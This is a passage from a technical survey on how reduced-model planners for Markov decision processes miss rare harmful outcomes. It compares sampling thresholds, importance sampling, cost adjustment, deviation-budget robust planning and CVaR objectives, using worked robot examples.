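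The heuristic from *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* switches to the full model where the chance of reaching an unsafe state, estimated from thirty samples, is at least 0.25. The table's second column gives the number of risky steps needed for the total chance of harm to reach 0.25. The third gives the probability that thirty independent draws contain no harm.

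| Chance of harm per step | Steps needed to reach 0.25 | Chance that 30 draws miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.02 | 15 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 29 | 74% |
| 0.001 | 288 | 97% |

The sidewalk robot has a 0.02 chance of sliding into the street on each low-speed step, so it gets the full model only if it has at least 15 of those steps ahead of it. If the chance were 0.001, it would need at least 288 steps.

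The last column describes the heuristic only approximately, because the program computes probabilities within the sampled parts of the problem instead of counting accidents in thirty trips. The heuristic's result therefore depends on whether a sample includes the unsafe state, and the paper doesn't specify which states a sample contains.

If a sample contains only the states that the walks visited, it includes the street only if the robot slides into it during a walk. Even if all 600 steps of thirty 20-step walks are on the sidewalk, and one action in four carries a 0.001 risk of a slide, there is an 86% chance that no walk enters the street. If the sample also includes every state that could have followed, it includes the street as soon as a walk reaches the sidewalk, and the program uses the correct probability of 0.001. This solves the sampling problem, but the threshold remains an obstacle.

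Lowering the threshold can spread the full model over much of the problem. Suppose 50 corridor positions all lead to a single ledge position, where the robot has a 0.02 chance of falling. If the robot is certain to reach the ledge, its chance of eventually falling is also 0.02 from every corridor position. All 51 positions therefore get the full model at a threshold of 0.02, and none of them gets it at 0.03.

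In the racetrack and sailing experiments, the program looked only one step ahead for side effects, which would limit the detail to states next to the danger. But if the 0.25 threshold applies to that one step, a slide with probability 0.1 is always too unlikely to meet it.

A planner with a full model can find rare outcomes without relying on chance, because the transition function lists every outcome, even one with a one-in-a-million probability. A program could start from each state that someone has marked as unsafe and look up which actions can lead there. This would find every outcome that leads to a marked state, however improbable, but going through all the transitions may take too long in a very large problem.

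Where sampling is unavoidable, the number of samples has to grow as the harm gets rarer. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the relative error of an estimate from m simulated trips as about

1 / √(m · p),

where p is the probability of the event. For p = 0.001, a thousand trips give an error as large as the probability itself. Reducing the error to 10% takes a hundred thousand trips.

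The standard answer is importance sampling, which requires someone to specify the rare event in advance. The simulator then makes that event more common and gives each occurrence less weight. If it raises the chance of a fall from 0.001 to 0.1, each fall counts as one hundredth of a fall. A thousand trips then contain about a hundred falls, and the relative error drops from 100% to about 9%. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) applies this idea to problems with very large state spaces, where ordinary simulation seldom reaches the rare event. It changes the transition probabilities so that the simulation reaches the event more often.

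The 2026 planner that avoids thin ice also uses samples, with Chowdhury and colleagues replacing the network's single prediction with eight sampled futures for each plan. If a plan has a 50% chance of a fall, there is only a 0.4% chance that none of the eight futures includes one. If the chance of a fall is 1%, that figure rises to 92%, and the planner would need 299 futures to have a 95% chance of including at least one fall. Using more than eight futures didn't help in their tests on four tasks, where the average success rate was 91.4% with 8 futures, 90.4% with 16 and 87.9% with 32. But the hazards in those tests were common, so eight futures were already enough to show most of them.

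They also tested a more cautious rule that judges each plan by the two worst of its eight futures. This gives more weight to a sampled fall, but it can't account for a fall that wasn't sampled.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that moments just before a possible accident were rare in the training data, even when hazards were common. They therefore drew half of the training sequences from such moments, which they found using the simulator's record of the agent's position. This requires knowing where the ice is, but it doesn't distort the probabilities, because they selected the sequences without looking at what happened next.

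### Harms that nobody labelled or modelled

A selector can also miss a harm because the objective or the model omits it. *Towards Safe World Models* separates these two cases. A model may predict correctly what will happen while the objective leaves out the harm, or the objective may be complete while the model's prediction is wrong. Under the rule that ranks a dropped outcome by its probability times the extra cost it causes, a fall with a probability of 0.001 and no cost attached scores 0.001 × 0 = 0 in the first case. In the second, a fall that is missing from the model scores 0 × 500 = 0. No choice of threshold or exception bound can recover either fall.

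Arief and colleagues ran into the first case while developing their warehouse experiments. In an early version, the model included contact with a person, but contact ended the trip at no further cost. A learning method based on value iteration therefore produced plans that aimed for contact as a way to finish. Arief and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty.

As an example of the second case, Saisubramanian and colleagues' overview of negative side effects mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product reached homes where people sleep on the floor. They write that designers miss such problems because side effects are hard to identify in advance, systems are used in places unlike those where they were tested, and users' preferences are hard to write down.

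A full model estimated from data may also lack a rare outcome. An outcome with a probability of 0.001 is absent from 200 recorded steps 82% of the time, and from 1,000 steps 37% of the time. When it is absent, the planner treats it as impossible, even if the planner uses the full model everywhere.

A program can learn about some harms without labels. Chowdhury and colleagues train a network to estimate how many steps it takes to get from one camera image to another. Training raises the estimate for randomly chosen pairs of images but keeps it at one step or less for images that follow each other in a recording. The recordings include falls from the ice into the water, so the estimate for that step stays low. No recording shows a way back out, so training doesn't keep the estimate from the water to the goal low, and it becomes very large. The program has in effect learned that the water is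 a dead end, without anyone labelling falls as bad.

The method works only for irreversible harms. A robot that slides into the street can drive back onto the sidewalk, so its recordings would include a way out, and the method wouldn't treat the street as a trap. The harm also has to be in the recordings. On the two robot-arm tasks, the arm broke in 15.5% and 21.6% of the training episodes, so 10,000 episodes contained more than 1,500 examples for each task. If the arm broke in one episode in a thousand, 10,000 episodes would contain only about ten examples.

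Learning from users' feedback has a similar limit, since people can report a rare accident only once it has happened. Of the ten approaches that Saisubramanian and colleagues compare in their overview, six are for frequent side effects, four make no distinction by frequency, and none is specifically for rare ones. Eight of the ten are for side effects that always occur under certain conditions, which excludes a slide that happens one time in ten. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that designers usually test for catastrophic failures before release, so the more frequent, less serious side effects need more attention than they get. That is reasonable for catastrophes that designers can think of and testing can reveal, but a test of 100 trips has about a 90% chance of missing an accident that happens once in a thousand trips.

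### Evidence from the published experiments

On the competition problems, LEARNING-DET kept two common harms, the flat tyre and the explosion of a block on the table, and dropped the rarest, the explosion of a block on another block, which had a probability of 0.1. These choices alone may not show how well learned selection captures rare harms.

But the program could keep only one outcome per action. If it had kept the rarer explosion, every live block in the model would have exploded as soon as the robot arm put it on another block, making it nearly impossible for a planner to build a tower. Dropping the explosion may therefore have been the less bad choice, and doesn't show that the program overlooked it. The flat tyre it kept had a probability of 0.5, so that choice is equally weak evidence of how it handles rare harm.

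The exploding blocks also show how harmless exceptions can use up the counter in a real benchmark. The learned model counts it as an exception when a block survives being put on the table, which happens 60% of the time. If a plan puts one live block on the table and then three on other blocks, the true chance that at least one of those three explodes is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. With k = 1, if the block on the table survives, that uses up the exception, and none of the later three can explode in the model. With k = 2 or more, the model includes the 27% chance. This may partly explain why Pineda and Zilberstein solved 252 rounds with k = 3 but only 214 with k = 1.

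The harms in the other experiments are not rare either:

| Experiment | What can go wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, LEARNING-DET | Flat tyre | 0.5 per move |
| Exploding blocks, LEARNING-DET | Explosion on the table or on a block | 0.4 or 0.1 |
| Racetrack, 0/1 model | Wrong acceleration or slip | 0.2 or 0.1 per move |
| Charging, 0/1 model | Owner announces departure | 0.2 or 0.05 |
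| Warehouse, Arief and colleagues | Slip; contact with a person in the picking zone | 0.1; 0.14 to 0.16 |
| Ice and similar hazards, Chowdhury and colleagues | Fall or breakage | 0.25 to 0.75 per crossing |

Chowdhury and colleagues set the hazard so that a typical crossing of four to eight steps fails half the time, which means a failure chance of 8% to 16% per step. In their mildest test, the chance of failure is 25% per crossing, or about 3.5% to 7% per step.

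None of the tests of learned or state-by-state selection in this table includes a harm with a probability of 1% or less, so they don't show how often learned selection keeps such a harm. The racetrack that Pineda and Zilberstein used for GREEDY-LEARN doesn't test this, because the worst outcome on it is losing a few moves.

Most of these experiments were also too small to detect rare failures. The 0/1 model had no unprepared encounters with unsafe states on several problems, each tested in 100 simulated trials, but a failure rate of 2% or 3% per trial could also produce that result. LEARNING-DET succeeded in all 500 tireworld rounds, which alone would rule out failure rates above about 0.6%. The car's route is a better reason for confidence, since it has a spare at every stop.

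In *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, the car using the 0/1 model entered unsafe states without a plan 17 times per trial on one racetrack. The paper's selector can therefore miss common dangers, and it is unlikely to do better on rare ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained their planner with a 50% hazard, then changed the probability without retraining. On the ice task, it beat a planner with a single predicted future by 23 percentage points when crossings failed 75% of the time, by 22 points at 50%, and by 7.5 points at 25%. The advantage has to shrink as the hazard becomes less common, because a reckless planner also does better when fewer crossings fail. At 1%, a planner that always crossed the ice would fall about twice in the 200 episodes they ran and would have a 13% chance of never falling, so a test of that size could hardly distinguish it from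 a careful planner.

In the warehouse experiment of Arief and colleagues, a robot driving alongside the picking zone slips towards it with probability 0.05 and then touches a person with probability 0.14, so the chance of contact is 0.7% per step. The final policy of their method led to contact on 1.6% of trips, the same as the optimal policy, compared with 27.3% for plain determinization with replanning. They calculated these rates exactly instead of estimating them by simulation, which could have missed rare accidents.

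However, most of the difference probably comes from a more common danger. The picking zone is two columns wide, and a robot that drives straight through it touches someone with probability 1 − 0.86² ≈ 26%, close to the 27.3% for plain determinization. The method also penalizes a known harm rather than learning which outcomes to keep.

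## Accounting for outcomes left out of the model

A planner can account for a rare outcome without keeping it in its model. It can add the expected damage to the cost of the action, or plan for a limited number of errors in the model's probabilities. It can also train in a simulator where rare events happen more often than in reality, or optimize an objective that gives harm more weight than an average does. Only the first of these methods was designed for reduced models.

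### Charging the action for the dropped outcomes

Saisubramanian and colleagues introduced cost adjustment in the same 2018 paper as portfolios. Let V be the optimal values in the full model. The true total cost of taking action a in state s, and acting optimally afterwards, is

Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′).

A planner that uses the reduced probabilities T′ gets a different sum. The adjusted cost C′ makes up the difference, so that C′(s,a) + Σ T′(s′|s,a) · V(s′) equals Q(s,a):

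C′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ T′(s′|s,a) · V(s′).

For example, suppose an action costs 1 and leads with probability 0.98 to a state with a remaining cost of 10, and with probability 0.02 to one with a remaining cost of 500. Its true expected total is 1 + 9.8 + 10 = 20.8. If the model drops the second outcome, the remaining cost appears to be 10, so the adjusted cost of the action is 20.8 − 10 = 10.8. Without the adjustment, the planner would calculate a total of 11. Arief and colleagues later used the single-outcome case of this formula for their warehouse robot.

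The adjusted cost can be negative if the dropped outcome is a good one. Suppose an action costs 1, leads with probability 0.98 to a state with a remaining cost of 100, and otherwise reaches the goal. Its true total is 99, so dropping the outcome that reaches the goal gives it an adjusted cost of 99 − 100 = −1. Negative costs are a problem for methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which assume there are none. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn of cycles with a negative total, which a planner could repeat forever to lower its cost. Such cycles can't occur with exact values and one outcome per action, because each adjusted cost is then at least V(s) − V(s′), and these differences sum to zero around a cycle. This guarantee doesn't hold when the costs are estimated.

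The main theoretical result is that a planner using the adjusted model chooses optimal actions for the real problem, as long as the goal remains reachable in the model through optimal actions. Reachability by some other route is not enough. For example, suppose a door opens on one try in ten, each try costs 1, and the way round costs 20. Trying the door until it opens costs 10 on average, so it is the better choice. But if the model keeps only the failed try, trying the door has an adjusted cost of 10 − 10 = 0 and leaves the robot where it is. The robot can then reach the goal in the model only by going round.

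Computing the exact adjustment is also circular, because it requires solving the full problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore generate small sample problems, solve them exactly, and learn to predict the adjusted costs from features of the state. This approximate version produced the nearly optimal sailing results described earlier when they tested it on reduced models, and they report similar results in several other domains. But the uncertainty in the sailing problem comes from ordinary changes of wind, so the sailing results are weak evidence of how well the method handles rare disasters.

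The choice of features matters a great deal when the disaster is rare. The delivery robot's ramp has an adjusted cost of 2 if a slide ends in the side corridor and 50.8 if it ends at the foot of a staircase. If one sample ramp in ten has a staircase and the features don't record this, a program that minimizes squared error will predict 6.88 for every ramp. The predicted total is then 8.88, compared with 5 through the offices, so the robot avoids even the harmless ramps. If one ramp in a hundred has a staircase, the prediction is about 2.49 and the total 4.49, so the robot takes every ramp, including the dangerous one.

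Even an exact adjustment changes only which action the planner chooses. A robot that slides into the street still has no planned action there, because the model doesn't include the slide. The adjustment also reproduces the full model's average, so a rare loss still adds very little to that average.

### Planning for a limited number of deviations

Robust planning allows for errors in the model's probabilities. The usual approach assumes the worst plausible probabilities in every state at once, which can make a plan far too cautious. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, assume instead that the real system deviates from its standard probabilities at most B times.

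They treat planning as a game against an imaginary opponent. After the agent chooses an action, the opponent either leaves the standard probabilities p⁰ in place or uses up one deviation and picks the worst probabilities from a given set U(s). The agent then learns whether a deviation took place. If d is the number of deviations left and action costs are known, the value of a state is

V(s,d) = minₐ max { C(s,a) + Σ p⁰(s′|s,a) · V(s′,d), max over p in U(s) of [ C(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · V(s′,d−1) ] }.

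When d is 0, only the first term remains. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the planner can compute these values by working backwards from the last step. Mannor and colleagues also allow the costs to deviate, and in an extended version a small deviation uses only a fraction of the budget.

The pair (s,d) has the same form as Pineda and Zilberstein's pair of state and exception counter, and it also requires B + 1 copies of every state. Their exception bound limits chance outcomes, which disappear from the model once the counter reaches 0. A deviation is instead a change in the probabilities, so every outcome of the standard model can still happen when d reaches 0. A stall on the ledge is an ordinary outcome of the standard model, so the robot can stall ten times without using up a deviation or removing the fall from the model.

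The opponent also ignores how likely a deviation is. Say the ledge robot is one step from the goal, with a cost cap of 500. It normally stalls with probability 0.15 and falls with probability 0.001, but ice can raise the chance of a fall to 0.05. Crossing costs

No deviations: (1 + 0.001 × 500) / 0.85 ≈ 1.76

One deviation: 1 + 0.15 × 1.76 + 0.05 × 500 ≈ 26.26

With B = 1, the robot prefers a detour that costs 10. If one step in a hundred is icy, crossing costs only about 2.05 on average, so the robot accepts nearly five times that cost to avoid the risk. It would choose the same plan if one step in a million were icy. In the extreme case where the standard model is a determinization and the opponent can substitute any omitted outcome, the method amounts to fault-tolerant planning with costs.

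Mannor and colleagues give a formula for choosing B. If deviations are independent and A is their expected number, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is no more than

A + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18A/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

For 50 steps with a 0.1 chance of a deviation on each, A is 5, and the formula gives B = 11 at 95% confidence, while the exact answer is 9. If the chance per step is 0.001, the formula gives B = 2, but about 95.1% of trips have no deviation, so B = 0 would meet the target. A more accurate calculation would remove the protection against the rare deviation. A designer who cares about rare harm has to base δ on how bad the harm is rather than use a conventional 95%.

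In their experiment, a shop orders stock every day for 100 days. Ten customers come on an average day, but on a "rush" day twenty arrive at once. Over 100,000 simulated runs, a deviation budget close to the expected number of rushes did about as well as an optimal policy that knew the probability of a rush. Allowing no deviations, or one every day, gave worse results. The experiment used a full model. It also didn't test protection against irreversible harm, because a rush costs the shop money but doesn't put it out of business.

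The method also requires the agent to notice deviations. Mannor and colleagues suggest that a helicopter pilot can see a storm and that a shop can recognize a rush. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, stresses that this is a strong assumption, because an agent that observes only the sequence of states generally can't tell which probabilities produced it. An agent that falls once on the ledge can't tell from the fall whether there was ice. Exceptions are easier to count because the agent can see which outcome occurred.

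Without this information the problem becomes much harder. Mannor and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard when the opponent fixes the deviations in advance and the agent doesn't observe them, so no known algorithm can solve all large cases in reasonable time. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) shows that finding the best policy that makes no random choices is NP-hard even with two steps and a single final reward that may deviate. Random choices can help considerably. If a robot can go to one of two depots and one of them may be empty, a fixed choice guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin gives it at least a 50% chance of reaching a stocked one. But Wu and colleagues note that random behaviour is hard to certify and for other road users to predict. For their two-step problem they found an algorithm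 that guarantees roughly a fifth of the best possible reward.

*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) extends the idea to other links between uncertain parameters. Its k limits how many different sets of future probabilities the past can leave possible, not how many exceptions can occur. With a budget of B deviations, there are at most B + 1 such sets. According to Grand-Clément, k can be very large for some kinds of uncertainty, and it is unclear how to extend the general method to tasks without a fixed end.

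### Making rare events common in simulation

Importance sampling, which simulates a rare event more often and gives each occurrence less weight, can also help an agent learn the value of a policy. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assume that a rare event happens with a known probability ε and that the simulator can raise this to ε̂. The learning program then multiplies what it learns from each step by

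ε / ε̂ after a rare event, and (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) otherwise.

The program also calculates how far to raise the rare event's probability, setting ε̂ to the share of the state's value that comes from that event. If a trip normally has a cost of 20 and a fall, with probability 0.001, raises it to 500, the fall contributes 0.5 to the expected cost and trips without a fall contribute 19.98. The simulator should therefore produce a fall about 2.4% of the time. A stumble that is equally rare but raises the cost only to 21 gets a rate of about 0.1%, its natural frequency. The extra samples thus go to rare events that are also harmful.

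In one test, on small random problems with a rare event of probability 0.001, an ordinary learning method was less accurate than the new method even with 2,300 times as many simulated steps. In a larger test, a program estimated the value of a policy for running a telecommunications network between ten cities. Each link naturally failed about once every 1,460 days, but the program learned to make each one fail about once every 54 days. Its estimates settled much faster than the ordinary method's, which eventually reached the same value. However, failures were common within each simulated episode even at the natural rate, because an episode lasted ten years and a network of nine links would have had about 22 failures in that time.

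Frank and colleagues assume that the event doesn't depend on the agent's action, which fits a gust of wind but not a fall that is more likely when the robot runs. They also only evaluate a given policy, so a planner would still need a way to find a better one.

The closest test on a simplified model comes from planning problems in which the agent can't fully observe its state. A planner called DESPOT draws a small number of scenarios and plans only for those (*HyP-DESPOT*, 2018). Each scenario fixes in advance the random numbers that decide how actions turn out, so it is a kind of determinization, but the set of scenarios still reflects the probabilities. Luo, Bai and colleagues added importance sampling to DESPOT in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (2020) and found that it improved performance when there were critical but rare events. If each of 100 scenarios has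 a 0.001 chance of including a fall, there is about a 90% chance that none does. If importance sampling raises the chance of a fall to 0.1 per scenario, the chance that none includes one drops to about 0.003%. LEARNING-DET could use the same idea, since its simulated trips may be too few to include a rare failure, but Pineda and Zilberstein didn't test this.

Some harms are rare because several unlikely events have to happen in a row. Temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow, can then do better than counting complete accidents. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that one form of it can reach a given relative accuracy with far less data. For example, if an accident needs three events, each with probability 0.1, a thousand complete trips contain one accident on average,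 so the relative error is about 100%. If the simulator can start from each stage, a third of the runs can go to each event, and multiplying the three estimates gives an error of about 28%. Splitting the runs doesn't help if the harm happens in a single step with probability 0.001, because there are no intermediate events to estimate separately.

A program can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. Once the plan is fixed, only the outcomes can vary. If an outcome with probability p is given length −ln p, the shortest path to a harmful state is the most likely way for the plan to go wrong. For the robot whose brake fails with probability 0.05 and whose wheel then slips with probability 0.05, that path has length 3.0 + 3.0 = 6.0, or a probability of 0.25%. The program could then add both outcomes to the reduced model and plan again. The search needs only the states that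 this one plan can lead to in the full model, usually far fewer than a search over all plans would need. Someone still has to mark which states are harmful.

### Objectives that put harm before average cost

All the methods so far can still produce a plan that accepts a small risk of disaster to save a little time. Kolobov and colleagues describe an alternative that first maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and then minimizes cost among the policies that achieve this maximum. In one of their examples, someone who misses a concert loses the price of the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection can be sensible. In another, climbers on Mount Everest may place infinite value on their own lives, in which case no saving in cost justifies a greater risk of death.

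The drawback is that this rule allows no trade-off, so a robot would accept a detour of 10,000 steps to reduce its chance of failure by one in a million.

It is also harder to compute. The probability of reaching the goal satisfies an equation like the one for costs, but that equation can have wrong solutions. If a robot can only go back and forth between two rooms, neither of which is the goal, its probability of reaching the goal is 0, but an estimate of 1 for both rooms also satisfies the equation. The algorithm has to find and remove such traps, which helps explain why the cost cap was so much faster in Kolobov and colleagues' tests.

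LEARNING-DET applies this rule when it chooses between determinizations, but within each one the planner still minimizes a capped cost. Changing the planner's objective wouldn't help if the model omits the harm. In the ledge model with k = 0, the ledge and the detour both reach the goal with probability 1, so the planner breaks the tie by cost and chooses the ledge. Cost adjustment doesn't solve this either, because it represents the fall as a higher cost, and the ledge route still reaches the goal every time in the model.

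A less absolute option is to minimize the average cost of the worst few per cent of trips, known as the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) applies it to stochastic shortest path problems, and argues that an ordinary average may be a poor guide for something that happens only once, such as a rover's trip on Mars. To see what difference it makes, take a direct route that costs 10, or 500 if a disaster happens, and a safe detour that costs 40:

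| Chance of disaster | Average cost of the direct route | Average of the worst 5% | Average of the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 108 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 10.5 | 19.8 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 10.05 | 10.98 | 59 |

A planner that minimizes the average always takes the direct route. One that uses the worst 5% of outcomes takes the detour only in the first row, and one that uses the worst 0.1% takes it in all three. The worst few per cent is therefore too broad a category for harms that happen once in a thousand trips.

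*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that CVaR equals the expected cost under the worst model errors allowed by a fixed budget. This connects CVaR to planning for limited deviations, though the budget works differently. When CVaR covers the worst 5% of trips, an imaginary opponent may make any complete course of events up to 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely. The limit applies to the product of all the changes along the way, so the opponent could make one event four times as likely and a later one five times. This limit keeps the planner from insuring against a one-in-a-million risk as if it were certain. However, an outcome dropped from the reduced model has probability zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so no choice of percentage can bring the outcome back.

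CVaR is hard to compute because the best action depends on past events as well as the current state. Both algorithms in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* take exponential time. Applying CVaR at each step makes the computation easier, but Grand-Clément notes that the result then depends on when costs occur as well as on how likely each total cost is. Applying it this way can also be far too pessimistic. For the robot with the faulty brake, applying the 5% rule to the whole trip raises the chance of rolling into the road used in planning from 0.25% to at most 5%. Applying the rule at each step raises the chances of the brake failure and the slip from 5% to 100% each, so the planner treats the accident as certain.

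A policy that minimizes CVaR can also waste effort on trips that go well. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) therefore looks for the policy with the lowest average cost among those with the best possible CVaR. It computes the highest total cost that could follow each action and rules out actions that could push the trip past the threshold where the bad cases begin. The agent can then choose the remaining action with the lowest average cost. In an example where CVaR is measured over the worst 10% of trips, this gives a lower average cost than an earlier method while keeping the optimal CVaR of 10.

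These CVaR algorithms work on full models. The nearest equivalent for a simplified model is the rule that Chowdhury and colleagues tested in their thin-ice experiments. It evaluates each plan by the two worst of its eight sampled futures.
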